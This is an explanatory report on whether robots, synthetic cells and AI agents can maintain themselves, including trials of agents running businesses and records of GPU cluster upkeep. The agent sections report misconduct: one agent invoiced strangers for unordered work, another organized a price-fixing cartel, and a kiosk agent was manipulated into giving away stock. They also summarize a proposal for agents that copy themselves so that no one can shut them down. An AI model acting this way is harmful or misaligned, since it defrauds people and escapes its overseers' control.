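The truss robots can also help make more robots. A tetrahedron with a walking stick stood on a raised platform, reached down through a slot and lifted the point where a triangle and a star were joined. The star's two loose ends then shuffled into place, forming a new tetrahedron that crawled away about ten minutes after the start. The team needed 61 trials to find a layout that worked, then succeeded in three of ten attempts. Operator error, low batteries and lost Wi-Fi connections caused most of the failures.

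The new robot lacks the walking stick that its helper used for lifting, so it would have to pick up a seventh link before it could help another robot in the same way. Nobody has shown a chain of such robots, each building the next.

An older system from Lipson's laboratory came closer to making a full copy of itself. In 2005 Zykov, Lipson and two colleagues showed a tower of four motorized cubes that could bend, pick up more cubes and stack them into an identical tower in about two and a half minutes. The new tower could do the same. But the researchers kept placing new cubes at fixed pick-up points, and the table supplied the electricity. Each cube already contained a motor, a processor and magnets, so the robots started with ready-made parts, as von Neumann had assumed for his 1948 machine.

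Xenobots copy themselves in a way that no known animal or plant does. In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston, Michael Levin and Bongard put them in a dish with thousands of loose frog stem cells. As the xenobots swam, they pushed the loose cells into piles. A large enough pile stuck together, grew the tiny beating hairs that xenobots swim with, and after some days began to push cells together itself. Round xenobots produced two generations at most. Offspring tended to be smaller than their parents, and eventually too small to gather a viable pile.

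A computer search for a better parent found a C shape, which scoops up more cells, and lines started by C-shaped parents lasted up to four generations. The researchers had to carve that shape, and offspring didn't inherit it, because a pile of loose cells rounds itself off whatever its parent's shape. In von Neumann's design, a parent passes its offspring a description of itself, but a xenobot's offspring get all their genes from cells that people put in the dish.

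The people who made xenobots disagree about what they are. In Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues' *Biological Robots*, Kriegman describes them as self-powered, self-repairing and self-replicating robots, while Blackiston avoids the word "xenobot" as nontechnical. Kriegman's description is accurate but leaves out the supply of fresh stem cells. *Mind the matter* makes clear that xenobots can't replicate without it. *Motile Living Biobots Self‐Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* reports that genetically unmodified cells from adult human windpipes can also form moving bodies, as frog embryo cells do.

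### Reviving a dead bacterium

A robot made of living cells already has the cells' own repair machinery. To find out what that machinery requires, researchers have taken two approaches, which *Bottom-Up Synthetic Biology for Artificial Cell Design* (2026) calls top-down and bottom-up. The top-down approach strips a living cell to its essentials, and its best-known product is the Venter laboratory's minimal bacterium.

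Transplanting a synthetic genome used to require a living recipient. In *Selection-free whole genome transplantation revives dead microbes*, Seidel, Assad-Garcia and colleagues (2026) report transplants into bacteria they had first killed with mitomycin C, a drug that links the two strands of DNA so that the cell can't copy its genome. After receiving a synthetic genome from a related species, some of the cells began to grow and divide under its control.

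Seidel and colleagues conclude that the new genomes went into dead cells, although the drug did not kill every recipient. Without the drug, about ten billion living recipients yielded 68 transplants on average. With it, only about 7,200 recipients could still grow, yet there were 25 transplants. To account for these, the survivors would have to be about 500,000 times better at accepting a genome than ordinary cells, which is unlikely. The researchers also gave treated cells a small ring of DNA that only a cell able to copy DNA can keep, and none of them kept it.

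"Dead" here means unable to replicate. The recipients still had intact membranes, ribosomes and enzymes that they had made while alive. The transplants stopped working at drug doses above 16 micrograms per milliliter, probably because the drug had also begun to block RNA and protein production. So a genome can restart a cell only if the cell's machinery still works. Once the revived bacterium is growing, it gradually replaces the inherited machinery with its own.

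### A cell built from non-living parts

The bottom-up approach starts with purified molecules. Earlier attempts usually managed one or two functions at a time. According to *Reconstituting alternative life using the test-bed of cell-free systems*, one kind of artificial cell grew and divided only once, and its daughters stayed attached until researchers separated them with a laser.

In July 2026 Kate Adamala, Aaron Engelhart and their teams at the University of Minnesota announced SpudCell, which combines more of these functions than any earlier artificial cell. Quanta Magazine's *For the First Time, a Cell Built From Scratch Grows and Divides* (2026) explains how it works:

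- **Body.** A bubble of lipid membrane holds the genome, ribosomes and a commercial kit of 36 enzymes for reading genes and making proteins.
- **Feeding.** The researchers add smaller bubbles filled with sugar, lipids, enzymes, ribosomes and other large molecules. A protein in the cell's membrane attracts these bubbles, which fuse with the cell and empty their contents into it.
- **Copying.** Enzymes adapted from other laboratories' work duplicate the DNA.
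- **Division.** Natural cells split with the help of an internal skeleton of protein fibers. In SpudCell, proteins crowd together on the membrane until the strain makes it bend and pinch in two.

The synthetic cell's genome has about 90,000 base pairs on seven rings of DNA, according to the University of Minnesota's *World's first synthetic cell with a complete life cycle* (2026). Adamala told Hunt (2026) that the cell was "an incredibly wimpy organism." In *Scientists say they have built a cell from scratch*, Hunt reports that one cycle takes about 12 hours, whereas *E. coli* divides every 30 minutes.

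SpudCell has no genes for metabolism, so it can't turn food into energy or building blocks. Smithsonian Magazine reports that the researchers supply even ATP, the molecule that powers most work in a cell. The ribosomes come from *E. coli*, so living bacteria still make the most complicated part of the cell.

There is also some doubt about how much of the cycle the cell carries out itself. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *« SpudCell », quand la cellule devient un système d'ingénierie* explains that in the experiments lasting several generations, the researchers divided the cells by forcing them through small openings. They showed separately that crowded proteins could divide the cells. In 2026 the Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that the physicist Cees Dekker found the study unconvincing and said that only one of 36 genes the team put into the cell was active during the experiments.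 If Dekker is right, ready-made enzymes from the kit did nearly all the work that the genome was supposed to direct. *Review of Gaut et al*, a reader's public comment on the paper, says the technical work is real but the claim of a complete cell cycle is overstated. That seems fair, since SpudCell shows that the separate functions can work in one kind of membrane bubble, but no one has yet shown a line of such cells going through the whole cycle unaided.

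The cells falter after five rounds of division. One possible reason, according to Scientific American's *Did scientists just create synthetic life?*, is that the ribosomes wear out or become too dilute. If a cell received no new ribosomes, each of its descendants would have on average 1/2⁵, or about 3%, of the original number after five divisions. Deliveries of new ribosomes slow this decline but evidently don't prevent it.

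The other possible reason is that daughter cells don't always inherit all seven rings of DNA. Only about 30% of cells have the complete genome after five rounds. If a daughter fails to inherit each ring independently with probability p, the share with a full set after five rounds is

(1 − p)^(7 × 5) = 0.3,

which gives p ≈ 0.034. A loss rate of 3.4% per ring per division is enough to ruin most of the population in two and a half days. After 20 rounds, fewer than 1% of cells would have a full set. If the same genome were on a single ring with the same loss rate, about 84% of cells would still have it after five rounds and half after 20. The team does plan to combine the seven rings into one. Living bacteria do much better because they actively move a copy of the chromosome into each half of the cell before dividing.

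SpudCells can compete with one another. The Minnesota team changed a gene so that some cells made more of the protein that captures food bubbles. These cells grew faster and outnumbered the original type after five generations, and their advantage was larger when food was scarce. But the researchers made the change themselves, and Adamala says the enzyme that copies the DNA is too accurate to produce useful mutations, so for now the cells can't evolve without help.

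Other laboratories have built some of what SpudCell lacks. *A synthetic cell with integrated DNA self-replication and lipid biosynthesis* (2026) reports a cell that combines DNA copying with the production of membrane lipids, which SpudCell gets in its food. In *A self-replicating artificial module-genome that generates bacterial chromosome replication system in vitro*, Yamagishi, Sonoyama and colleagues (2026) made a ring of 53,000 base pairs that encodes all 26 proteins of a copying system from *E. coli*, and that system copies the ring. *In situ activated peptide amphiphiles form discrete phase-separated domains* describes a very different kind of synthetic cell, a droplet with no genome that has to keep reacting to exist. It forms only while researchers supply a chemical fuel and decays when the fuel runs out.

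None of these systems makes its own ribosomes. A ribosome consists of dozens of proteins and several strands of RNA that must assemble in the right order. The Minnesota team and a group at the Riken institute in Japan are both working on this problem. López-Díaz and Gershenson argue that the main obstacle to building a cell is organizing its ingredients rather than identifying them. Ribosomes are an example, since biologists know all the parts but still struggle to make a synthetic cell produce and assemble them.

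*The Triadic Principle of Biology* proposes a test for when outside help disqualifies a synthetic cell from being autonomous. The cell fails if, over more than several generations, it depends on a highly specific input that it can't make itself. A cell that needs sugar would usually pass, because sugar is a simple substance available from many sources, but a cell that needs a supply of ribosomes would fail. The test also works for robots if one counts rounds of part replacement instead of generations. Electricity, like sugar, is available from many sources, but a Truss Link or a motorized cube is as specific to its robot as a ribosome is to a cell.

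| System | Parts supplied from outside | Energy supplied from outside | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-legged robot (Cully and colleagues) | None; broken legs stayed broken | Electricity | Walking speed, chosen by the designers |
| Self-healing soft gripper | None for small cuts | Heat for healing, air pressure for movement | Recovered performance, measured by the researchers |
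| Truss robots (Wyder and colleagues) | Complete links | Charged batteries in each link | Shapes chosen by the researchers |
| Towers of motorized cubes | Complete cubes | Electricity through the table | An identical tower |
| Xenobots | Living frog cells | Yolk already inside the cells | Swimming offspring that gather new piles |
| Revived bacteria (Seidel and colleagues) | A synthetic genome and a dead cell with working machinery, once | Nutrients | Whether the cells grow and divide |
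| SpudCell | Ribosomes, enzymes, lipids and other large molecules, every generation | ATP and sugar | Mostly the researchers' measurements; in the competition, number of offspring |

Of these systems, only the revived bacteria can keep renewing and copying their whole bodies without more ready-made parts from outside. But they started with working machinery that a living cell had made.

### Why robot bodies are hard to maintain

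The robots fall short for several practical reasons, and better software would remove only some of them.

Robots contain too many kinds of parts to reuse their material as cells do. Wyder and colleagues point out that living things build a huge variety of proteins from only about 20 amino acids, so a cell can break down a protein it no longer needs and build a different one from the pieces. A robot can't turn a worn gear into a circuit board. The Truss Link design reduces this problem by making every large part the same, but each link still contains motors, batteries, magnets, springs and electronics from different factories. If one small motor fails, the robot has to discard the whole link, which costs more than $200 in materials. Smaller and simpler modules would waste less. Wyder and colleagues hope eventually to build robots from millions of microscopic modules, but today's motors are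 too big and too weak.

Robot motors wear with use and don't recover. In the truss experiments, a loose motor shaft was enough to make a triangle get stuck, and further use only makes such a fault worse. By contrast, *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* describes a robot muscle made of living tissue that gets stronger as it works. However, the tissue has to be fed and kept in suitable conditions.

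Adding more modules also creates problems, because a truss robot's weight grows in proportion to the number of links while the strength of its magnetic joints grows more slowly. Three-dimensional structures are prone to separate when more than four link ends meet at one point.

Cully's robot could compensate for damage without a diagnosis because it only needed to measure its walking speed. To replace a part, a robot has to identify which part has failed. The truss robots handle the easiest case, in which a link detects that its own battery is low. They have no sensors for a cracked bar or a slipping gear, and adding cameras or motion sensors would require more computing power in every link.

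Cells largely avoid the problem because they keep replacing their proteins, including many that still work. A robot could do the same by changing parts on a schedule, but it would use many more parts. Suppose a robot has 100 parts that fail at random, each lasting 1,000 hours on average. Replacing only the failed parts would take about one new part every ten hours. Also renewing all of them every 100 hours would take at least ten times as many. A cell can sustain this turnover because it recycles the old material internally.

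**Storing and sharing energy.** Each Truss Link carries its own batteries and has no circuit for recharging them. Earlier modular robots could pass electricity between modules through their connectors, but the contacts had to line up, so the modules could join only at certain angles. The Truss Link's swiveling magnets let links join at almost any angle but don't carry power between them. As a result, a robot may discard an otherwise working link because its battery is empty. In an animal, by contrast, blood carries fuel to every cell, and each cell uses it to make its own ATP.

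Progress in AI could help most directly with control. Wyder and colleagues want to replace the human operator with learned controllers, which would have to cope with a body that changes shape whenever it gains or loses a link. Training them requires a faster simulator, and skills learned in simulation may not carry over to the real robot, given the sixfold difference between the simulated and the real triangle. If the work succeeds, a robot could decide when to shed a link and which replacement to pick up, but someone would still need to make the links and charge their batteries.

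## Trials of AI agents that had to earn their own running costs

A machine that can't make its own parts or electricity could still pay for them, much as most people buy food they didn't grow. AI agents can write, program and sell things online, and anyone with money can rent the computers they run on. An agent maintains itself economically when its income covers the cost of its computation, storage and other services.

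An agent that earned its own running costs would still be less self-sufficient than an organism. Part of what it paid a cloud company would go to the technicians who look after the hardware, so it would depend on people being willing to sell it their work. But it would no longer depend on a particular owner wanting to keep it running.

### What breaking even requires

Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, describe an AI system that could carry on after its developer lost interest. They set four conditions:

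- **Operational independence.** The system uses tools, runs programs and deals with online services without real-time human oversight.
- **Resource autonomy.** It obtains and spends enough money or computing credit to keep running without a fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence.** It can move or copy itself to other computers, so that no single person or company can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability.** It changes its behavior, strategies or tools when its surroundings change.

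Economic self-maintenance is the core of resource autonomy. Qu and colleagues write the break-even point as

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transactions + retries,

where all the amounts cover the same period, such as a week. Inference is the cost of running the model, cloud is the rent for servers and storage, and retries are what the agent wastes on failed attempts.

Breaking even on average isn't quite enough, because income varies and an agent with an empty account stops. Suppose an agent starts with a balance B, its daily surplus averages μ, and the surplus varies from day to day with a standard deviation of σ. If the days are independent, the chance that the balance ever reaches zero is roughly

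e^(−2μB/σ²).

An agent that starts with $600 and averages a surplus of $5 a day, with a daily standard deviation of $30, has about a 0.1% chance of ever running out of money. If the average surplus is $1 a day, the chance is 26%, and if it is zero, the agent is certain to run out eventually. A self-funding agent therefore needs a comfortable average surplus or a large reserve, and Qu and colleagues include reserves in their design.

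Qu and colleagues consider such agents a near-term possibility because the necessary pieces (digital wallets, rented servers, agents that do paid work) already exist. They cite an AI developer's claim that its model costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 for a week without pause, and a man's report that his agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. If the cheaper model could do the same work, its earnings would just about cover that cost, before other expenses. But the report covered a single week, and the income depended on a platform that could change its rules. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves over long periods.

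### OpenLife's budget

Masumori and colleagues looked for such evidence in the OpenLife trial. They ran six agents, each with its own long-term memory and access to the internet, and assigned them no job. Two agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Gemma 4, a smaller model on a local machine. The paper covers about twelve weeks, up to mid-June 2026.

Every call to the model reduced an agent's budget, and an agent that ran out was considered dead. The budget represented real spending on computation, whereas the energy in Masumori and Ikegami's earlier Sugarscape study was only a number in a simulation. The starting balance was $600. The first agent, sami, wrote in a post on a programmers' website (sami openlife, *$600 to Live*) that its instructions were "Live freely" and that the money was meant to last thirty days.

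At first, a timer woke the agent every five minutes, even at night. Each time, the agent read its notes on its identity and what it had been doing, then went back to sleep. Each waking cost a few cents, and together they used up most of the daily budget, so the researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves.

The agents also tried to earn money. In samiopenlife's *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, sami lists five attempts that failed within the first 40 days:

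- One blogging platform banned its account and a second suspended it, neither with an explanation.
- A third limited how often it could post.
- A marketplace for AI agents rejected all its bids for work.
- Another marketplace listed it but never produced a job.

None of the six earned enough to keep running after the starting balance ran out, so from 9 May the researchers paid a "basic income" of $15 a day. The daily payment also made "death" much milder. An agent that overspent stopped only until the budget reset at seven the next morning, according to samiopenlife's *What $15 a Day Buys You*.

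Around day 79, sami collected its essays into a short book and offered it for sale online. On day 85, a stranger bought a copy for $5, the first money an OpenLife agent had earned outside a task the researchers assigned.

### How much of its costs did sami cover?

Masumori and colleagues give the allowance as $15 a day, without saying whether that was for each agent or for all six together. It was probably per agent, since sami describes it as its own daily budget. The day-79 post, however, gives the budget as $30 a day. Neither of sami's totals reliably shows what it spent, because both multiply the latest daily rate by the agent's whole lifetime, including the weeks when it was funded by the $600.

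A rough estimate is still possible. The agent started on 27 March, so day 85 was 19 June, the 42nd day of the allowance. If sami used the whole starting balance and then $15 every day, it cost

$600 + 42 × $15 = $1,230.

The $5 sale covered about 0.4% of that, or eight hours of the allowance. Sami also reports earning $50 in its second week by building a bot for a client. The researchers don't count this as independent income, perhaps because they had arranged the job. Including it raises the share to about 4.5%. With an allowance of $30 a day, the shares would be 0.3% and 3%.

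The one sale is also weak evidence of a market. The book's title was *Living AI*, and sami's blog asked readers to help keep the agent running. The buyer may have paid for the novelty of supporting an AI, which would appeal less if thousands of agents asked for support.

### Problems with interpreting the trial

OpenLife was a demonstration with no control group, and the researchers kept changing it. The most important change was to the agents' instructions. The software they ran on included a clause under which they had no independent goals and must not pursue self-preservation, replication or resources. The researchers removed it in late April and told the agents that they were "artificial life, living in the real world." They also relabeled the agents' conversation records from "Assistant" and "User" to "Self" and "Other."

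After that, the agents sent many more messages that nobody had prompted. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate spontaneous behavior from the effect of the new wording. The old clause may also partly explain why Sami didn't cover its running costs in its first thirty days, because it told the agent not to seek resources and the researchers removed it only at about the end of that period. The later weeks are a fairer test, and Sami earned $5 in them.

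People also helped throughout by creating accounts, repairing failures and adding tools that the agents asked for. Without this help, the agents would presumably have earned even less.

The agents could also find out what the experiment was about. This wasn't in their prompts, but nobody hid it from them, and several discussed the research. An agent that knows it is supposed to be artificial life may write about survival because the role calls for it, so its essays are poor evidence of a drive to survive, though this doesn't affect the bank balance.

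### Doing a task and finding one

Masumori and colleagues attribute the low earnings partly to the agents and partly to the internet, which is designed for human users. Websites require users to give phone numbers and solve puzzles meant to keep programs out, and they allow agents to be used as tools but not to act for themselves.

The researchers noticed that a model good at solving problems it was given was much weaker at finding and solving the problems that mattered for its own survival. One agent composed more than a thousand pieces of music, and Sami had published 45 articles on one site by day 79, but nobody had agreed to pay for this work. Someone who assigns a task has already decided that the result is worth having, and can usually say when the task is finished. An agent that has to support itself must work out what somebody would buy, compare the likely price with the cost of producing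 it, and give up quickly on ideas that don't sell.

OpenLife suggests dividing the agent into one part that chooses goals and another that carries out the concrete tasks it is given. This might help, but the trial can't show how much of the problem it would solve, because no agent was directly told to make money. Agents in other trials were given that instruction.

### Agents told to make a profit

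Several companies gave agents real money and a business to run in 2026. Three of these trials reported enough figures to estimate how much of the costs the agents' sales covered:

| Trial | Length | Sales | Costs | Share of costs covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs: seven agents, each told to make money | 72 hours | $0 | About $3,160, including $2,800 for computation | 0% |
| Andon Labs: three models, each running five businesses | 77 hours | $826 | About $3,570, excluding computation | 23% |
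| Andon Labs: Luna, an agent running a shop | About five months | About $20,000 | About $60,000 to $80,000 | 25% to 33% |

The agents in Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) each received a computer, $300, a bank account and the instruction to make as much money as possible. Together they sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors to their websites. Computation cost about eight times as much as everything the agents bought and came to about $133 per agent per day.

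Some agents used methods that a real business couldn't have kept up for long. One running on Qwen 3.8 offered paid checks of people's software. When email services blocked its messages, it sent strangers invoices through the payment company instead, billing them $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. Another agent sent so many emails to job seekers that one complained publicly. The researchers stopped both agents and canceled the invoices. Almost every agent spent most of its time asleep, and one slept for over 40 hours straight.

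Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes an earlier trial in which the agent took over a working phone app, so it didn't have to think of a product. In 24 hours the app went from 61 users to 66 with no new revenue, and the experiment lost $447.

In the newest trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, much stronger models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon) invented and ran 15 businesses, all of which lost money. Each business started with $1,000 on 30 November, according to *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026). The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required delivery within 24 hours.

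| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first because it spent the least. It also turned away paying customers because it read the delivery rule too strictly. Spending little makes a starting balance last longer, but an agent with no income still runs out of money eventually. Fable's result is more informative about economic self-maintenance because its sales, mostly of funeral programs and energy reports for builders, covered about 41% of what its businesses spent.

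Fable turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, with the same advertising and average sale, it would have nearly broken even, with revenue of about $1,640 against costs of about $1,710. However, filling the extra orders might have added costs, and the revenue would still not have covered the cost of computation. The trial also lasted only three days, and many new businesses run by people would lose money in their first three days.

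These agents had a clear order to make money, so the lack of an assigned goal can't fully explain OpenLife's result. But making money is still a very open task, because the agent has to choose a product and find customers for it. Most of these businesses failed at that stage.

### A shop and a café

The longer trials have real premises and human staff. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes how Andon Labs signed a three-year lease in San Francisco at $7,500 a month and gave Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude, $100,000 to open a shop. Luna chose what to sell, hired two workers, and brought in contractors to fit out the shop. According to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, Luna predicted a profit within three months, though the founders thought this unlikely.

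etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 was left after about five months. If the sales revenue of about $20,000 went back into the shop's budget, the shop had spent about $60,000. Andon Labs also owed Anthropic about $20,000 for the model. It isn't clear whether that came out of the same budget, so the table gives a range. Either way, sales brought in only about enough to pay for the AI that ran the shop, leaving nothing for rent, wages or stock. The shop was charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25, although one of Andon Labs' founders had told Observer that Luna was good at setting prices.

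The store relied on people for more than serving customers. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay, and it had to step in several times because Luna didn't reliably follow labor law. In August Luna decided to dismiss a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. An agent that forgets its own rules within months would struggle to look after anything for years without supervision.

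Andon Labs' café in Stockholm, which opened in April, is doing no better. An agent called Mona, running on Google's Gemini, arranged the electricity and internet contracts, obtained permits and hired baristas, who make and serve the coffee. It also ordered 120 eggs, although the kitchen had no stove. Republic World's *Human Barista, AI Boss?* reported in May that the café had taken in more than $5,700, but that less than $5,000 remained of a budget of over $21,000, much of which had gone on one-time setup costs. Those costs can't explain the later results. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit*, found that by November the café was making fewer than ten sales on most days, and that on many days running Mona cost at least as much as the café took in.

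### Where agents did make a profit

Project Vend, a partnership between Anthropic and Andon Labs, is the main real-world success. According to Observer, a Claude agent called Claudius started by running a vending business in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It lost money at first, partly because employees talked it into steep discounts. Anthropic thought the model was trying too hard to be helpful and making business decisions the way a kind friend would.

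The two companies then redesigned the system, adding one agent to design merchandise and another to act as chief executive. Claudius got better at finding products and setting prices that left a margin. The business eventually became profitable and expanded to Anthropic's offices in New York and London.

This shows that AI agents can run a small business at a profit under favorable conditions, most of which people supplied. Anthropic provided the sites and plenty of curious customers. People worked out why the first version was losing money and fixed it. They also had to handle the goods, since Claudius had no body. For economic self-maintenance, the business would also have to earn enough from snacks and merchandise to pay for the model.

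The success was hard to repeat in a less friendly office. In December 2025, two Claude agents, one again acting as chief executive, ran a kiosk at the *Wall Street Journal* with $1,000 to start. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that the business was ruined after ordering a PlayStation, several bottles of wine and a live fish. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) adds that the reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its stock.

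Agents do far better in simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year, starting with $500 and paying a $2 daily fee. It must negotiate with suppliers, some of them dishonest, and handle late deliveries and refund demands. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of $15,515 over five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

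A gain of about $15,000 might well cover the cost of running the model. A run outputs 60 to 100 million tokens (pieces of words), so even at 100 million the agent would break even if output cost $150 per million tokens, not counting the cost of the text it reads. But the simulation provides the customers, in numbers that depend on price, season and weather, so the agent never has to persuade anyone to visit. It also pays no wages. While the simulated profits are good evidence that models can buy, price and restock sensibly over a long period, they are weak evidence that models could earn a living on their own.

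Profit may also conflict with good behavior. In a version with competing vending machines, Claude Opus 4.6 organized a price-fixing cartel and sent rivals to expensive suppliers. Etailment reports that one of Andon Labs' founders was pleased with how kindly Luna treated its staff, but noted that more ruthless models had made more money in tests. Qu and colleagues worry that an agent dependent on its earnings could drift into fraud if it paid better than honest work. They think training models to respect legal and ethical limits would reduce this risk but not remove it.

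None of these results suggests a permanent barrier. Models are improving, and the best score on Vending-Bench 2 has risen by about $820 a month. Qu and colleagues point out that an agent would need only one profitable niche, not general business skill. An agent with cheap computation and no premises would also need to earn much less to cover its costs than Luna, which has to pay rent and two salaries.

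### Copies and offspring

An agent that earned more than it spent could use the surplus to run more copies of itself. In tests, AI models have copied themselves to other computers when people told them to. The popular name for this is self-replication, as in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (Bonifacic, 2026). Qu and colleagues call it reproduction if each copy can earn, adapt and make further copies.

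It is still copying in the sense used here, because it adds no new computers. If all suitable computers were in use, a rich agent could outbid other customers for them, but the supply would grow only if somebody built more.

Qu and colleagues argue that a family of agents could survive if new copies started up faster than people shut the old ones down. However, every copy has running costs. The 15 businesses in Andon Labs' latest trial lost an average of $183 each in just over three days, not counting the cost of computation. A hundred more like them would lose about $18,000 over the same period, and probably more if they competed for the same customers. Until an agent can cover its own costs, each new copy increases the amount that somebody else has to pay.

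## Records of the human work that keeps AI hardware running

Even an AI agent that paid its own bills would depend on people to repair the computers, run the power plants and make the chips. The best public record of how much upkeep the computers need comes from training clusters, because several companies have published their failure logs. In a training cluster, thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most of an AI model's arithmetic, work together on the same model. They have to exchange results after every step, so one failed GPU can stop all the others.

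### How often the hardware fails

The best-known record is *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a model on 16,384 GPUs. Over 54 days, unexpected faults interrupted the training 419 times. The average time between interruptions was

54 × 24 hours ÷ 419 ≈ 3.1 hours.

Dividing the total running time of all the chips by the number of interruptions gives the figure per chip:

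16,384 × 54 days ÷ 419 ≈ 2,110 days, or 5.8 years.

Meta had an interruption every three hours because it had 16,384 chips that could fail. At the same failure rate per chip, someone with a single chip might have waited almost six years for an interruption.

The 5.8 years does not measure a chip's lifespan, because a restart fixes many faults and 151 of the 419 interruptions had causes outside the GPUs, such as software bugs, network cables and maintenance. Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused the other 268, or one for every nine years of GPU use.

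Two newer records allow the same calculation. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) covers 63 servers with eight GPUs each, and *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for two larger clusters at Meta.

| Cluster | GPUs | Failure record | Hours between interruptions | Years per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 | 419 in 54 days | 3.1 | 5.8 |
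| Lablup | 504 | 17 in 55 days | 78 | 4.5 |
| Meta, later cluster | About 32,000 | 2.3 per 1,000 servers per day | 2.6 | 9.5 |
| Meta, largest cluster | About 100,000 | One every 18 minutes | 0.3 | 3.4 |

The third row assumes eight GPUs per server. The Lablup figure is based on only 17 failures, so with sampling error alone, the true value could be anywhere from about three to eight years per chip.

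If a 100,000-GPU cluster failed at the same rate per GPU as Meta's 32,000-GPU cluster, it would be interrupted about every 50 minutes. Salpekar and colleagues report an interruption every 18 minutes at that size. The number of failures may grow faster than the number of chips, perhaps because a cluster that large spreads over several buildings and needs a more complicated network. The two figures may also measure different things.

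### What software can recover by itself

During training, software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and other data needed to continue. When a server fails, the software stops the job, brings in a spare server, loads the last checkpoint and repeats the lost work. Meta's engineers had to make only three significant interventions in the 54 days of Llama 3 training, and the cluster spent more than 90% of its time on useful work.

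This method wastes a lot of time in very large clusters. With 100,000 GPUs, a restart took up to ten minutes and a failure occurred every 18 minutes, so only 44% of the time went into training. Salpekar and colleagues divided the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each of which trains its own copy of the model on different data and regularly combines its results with the others, so a failure stops only one group. This cut the delay to about three minutes and raised the share of time spent training to 80%.

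Other operators have also made recovery much faster. *SIGMA* (2025) reports that on a cluster of about 2,000 new AI chips, the average recovery time fell from 2.5 hours in March 2025 to about ten minutes in July, while the longest run without a failure rose from 24 to 80 hours. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 97% useful time over three months on 9,600 GPUs. To avoid waiting for an exact diagnosis, ByteDance's software may remove a group of eight machines when only one or two are faulty, bring in standby machines and leave the detailed tests for later.

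The share of failures that software can fix without touching the hardware varies by cluster. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) cites figures showing that engineers resolved 22.7% of failures in 19 large jobs at ByteDance by restarting the training programs on the same machines, compared with 73% in a study of 256 GPUs.

Lablup's log shows what fixing the other failures may involve. The GPU's driver recorded an error code for ten of the 17 failures in the log. As a first response to these codes, Nvidia, which makes the GPUs, recommends restarting the program for two of the failures, resetting a GPU for six and rebooting the server for two. Software can do all of these, but they don't always fix the fault. Three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job, in some cases because it had repeatedly slowed the training down.

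Software is worst at handling silent data corruption, in which a chip gives wrong answers without reporting an error. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors of this general kind to seven servers, but engineers took from several hours to several days to find the causes. In one case, 32 neighboring weights out of two trillion suddenly jumped to enormous values. Wan and colleagues found that Nvidia's diagnostic tool detected only 70% of silent data corruption.

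### How long the spares would last

Bringing in a spare server compensates for a failure but does not repair the broken server. The count of three interventions at Meta covers only the work needed to keep the training job running, and excludes any later work on the servers that automation had removed.

*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many of the failures requiring repair by the manufacturer. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) projects that large systems would need 5% to 20% spare capacity to handle GPU failures. These figures allow a rough estimate of how long a cluster could stay at full size without human maintenance. If it needed 1,000 servers and permanently lost 20 to 50 a month, 50 spares would last one to two and a half months, and 200 spares would last four to ten months.

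If the same percentage of the remaining servers failed every month after that, half would have failed after 14 to 34 months. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, since some failed servers would work again after a reset, but it also assumes that the power, cooling and network never fail. A cluster without technicians would probably decline over months or a few years rather than stop at once.

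### Repairs at Google

Diagnosis is the most automated part of hardware repair. Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026), in *HardwareDx*, describe how it works at Google:

1. Monitoring software takes a suspect machine offline.
2. A series of stress tests runs on it for many hours.
3. HardwareDx, a neural network, estimates which of the machine's more than 100 replaceable parts are faulty. It uses the test results and a map of how the parts connect. For example, if two GPUs disappear and both depend on the same connection, it suspects the connection. If they use separate ones, it suspects the GPUs or the board that holds them.
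4. The system prescribes a repair. For a faulty main processor, the first step is to unplug it and put it back, the second is to replace it, and the third is to replace the motherboard.
5. A technician carries out the repair, and the machine goes back to testing.

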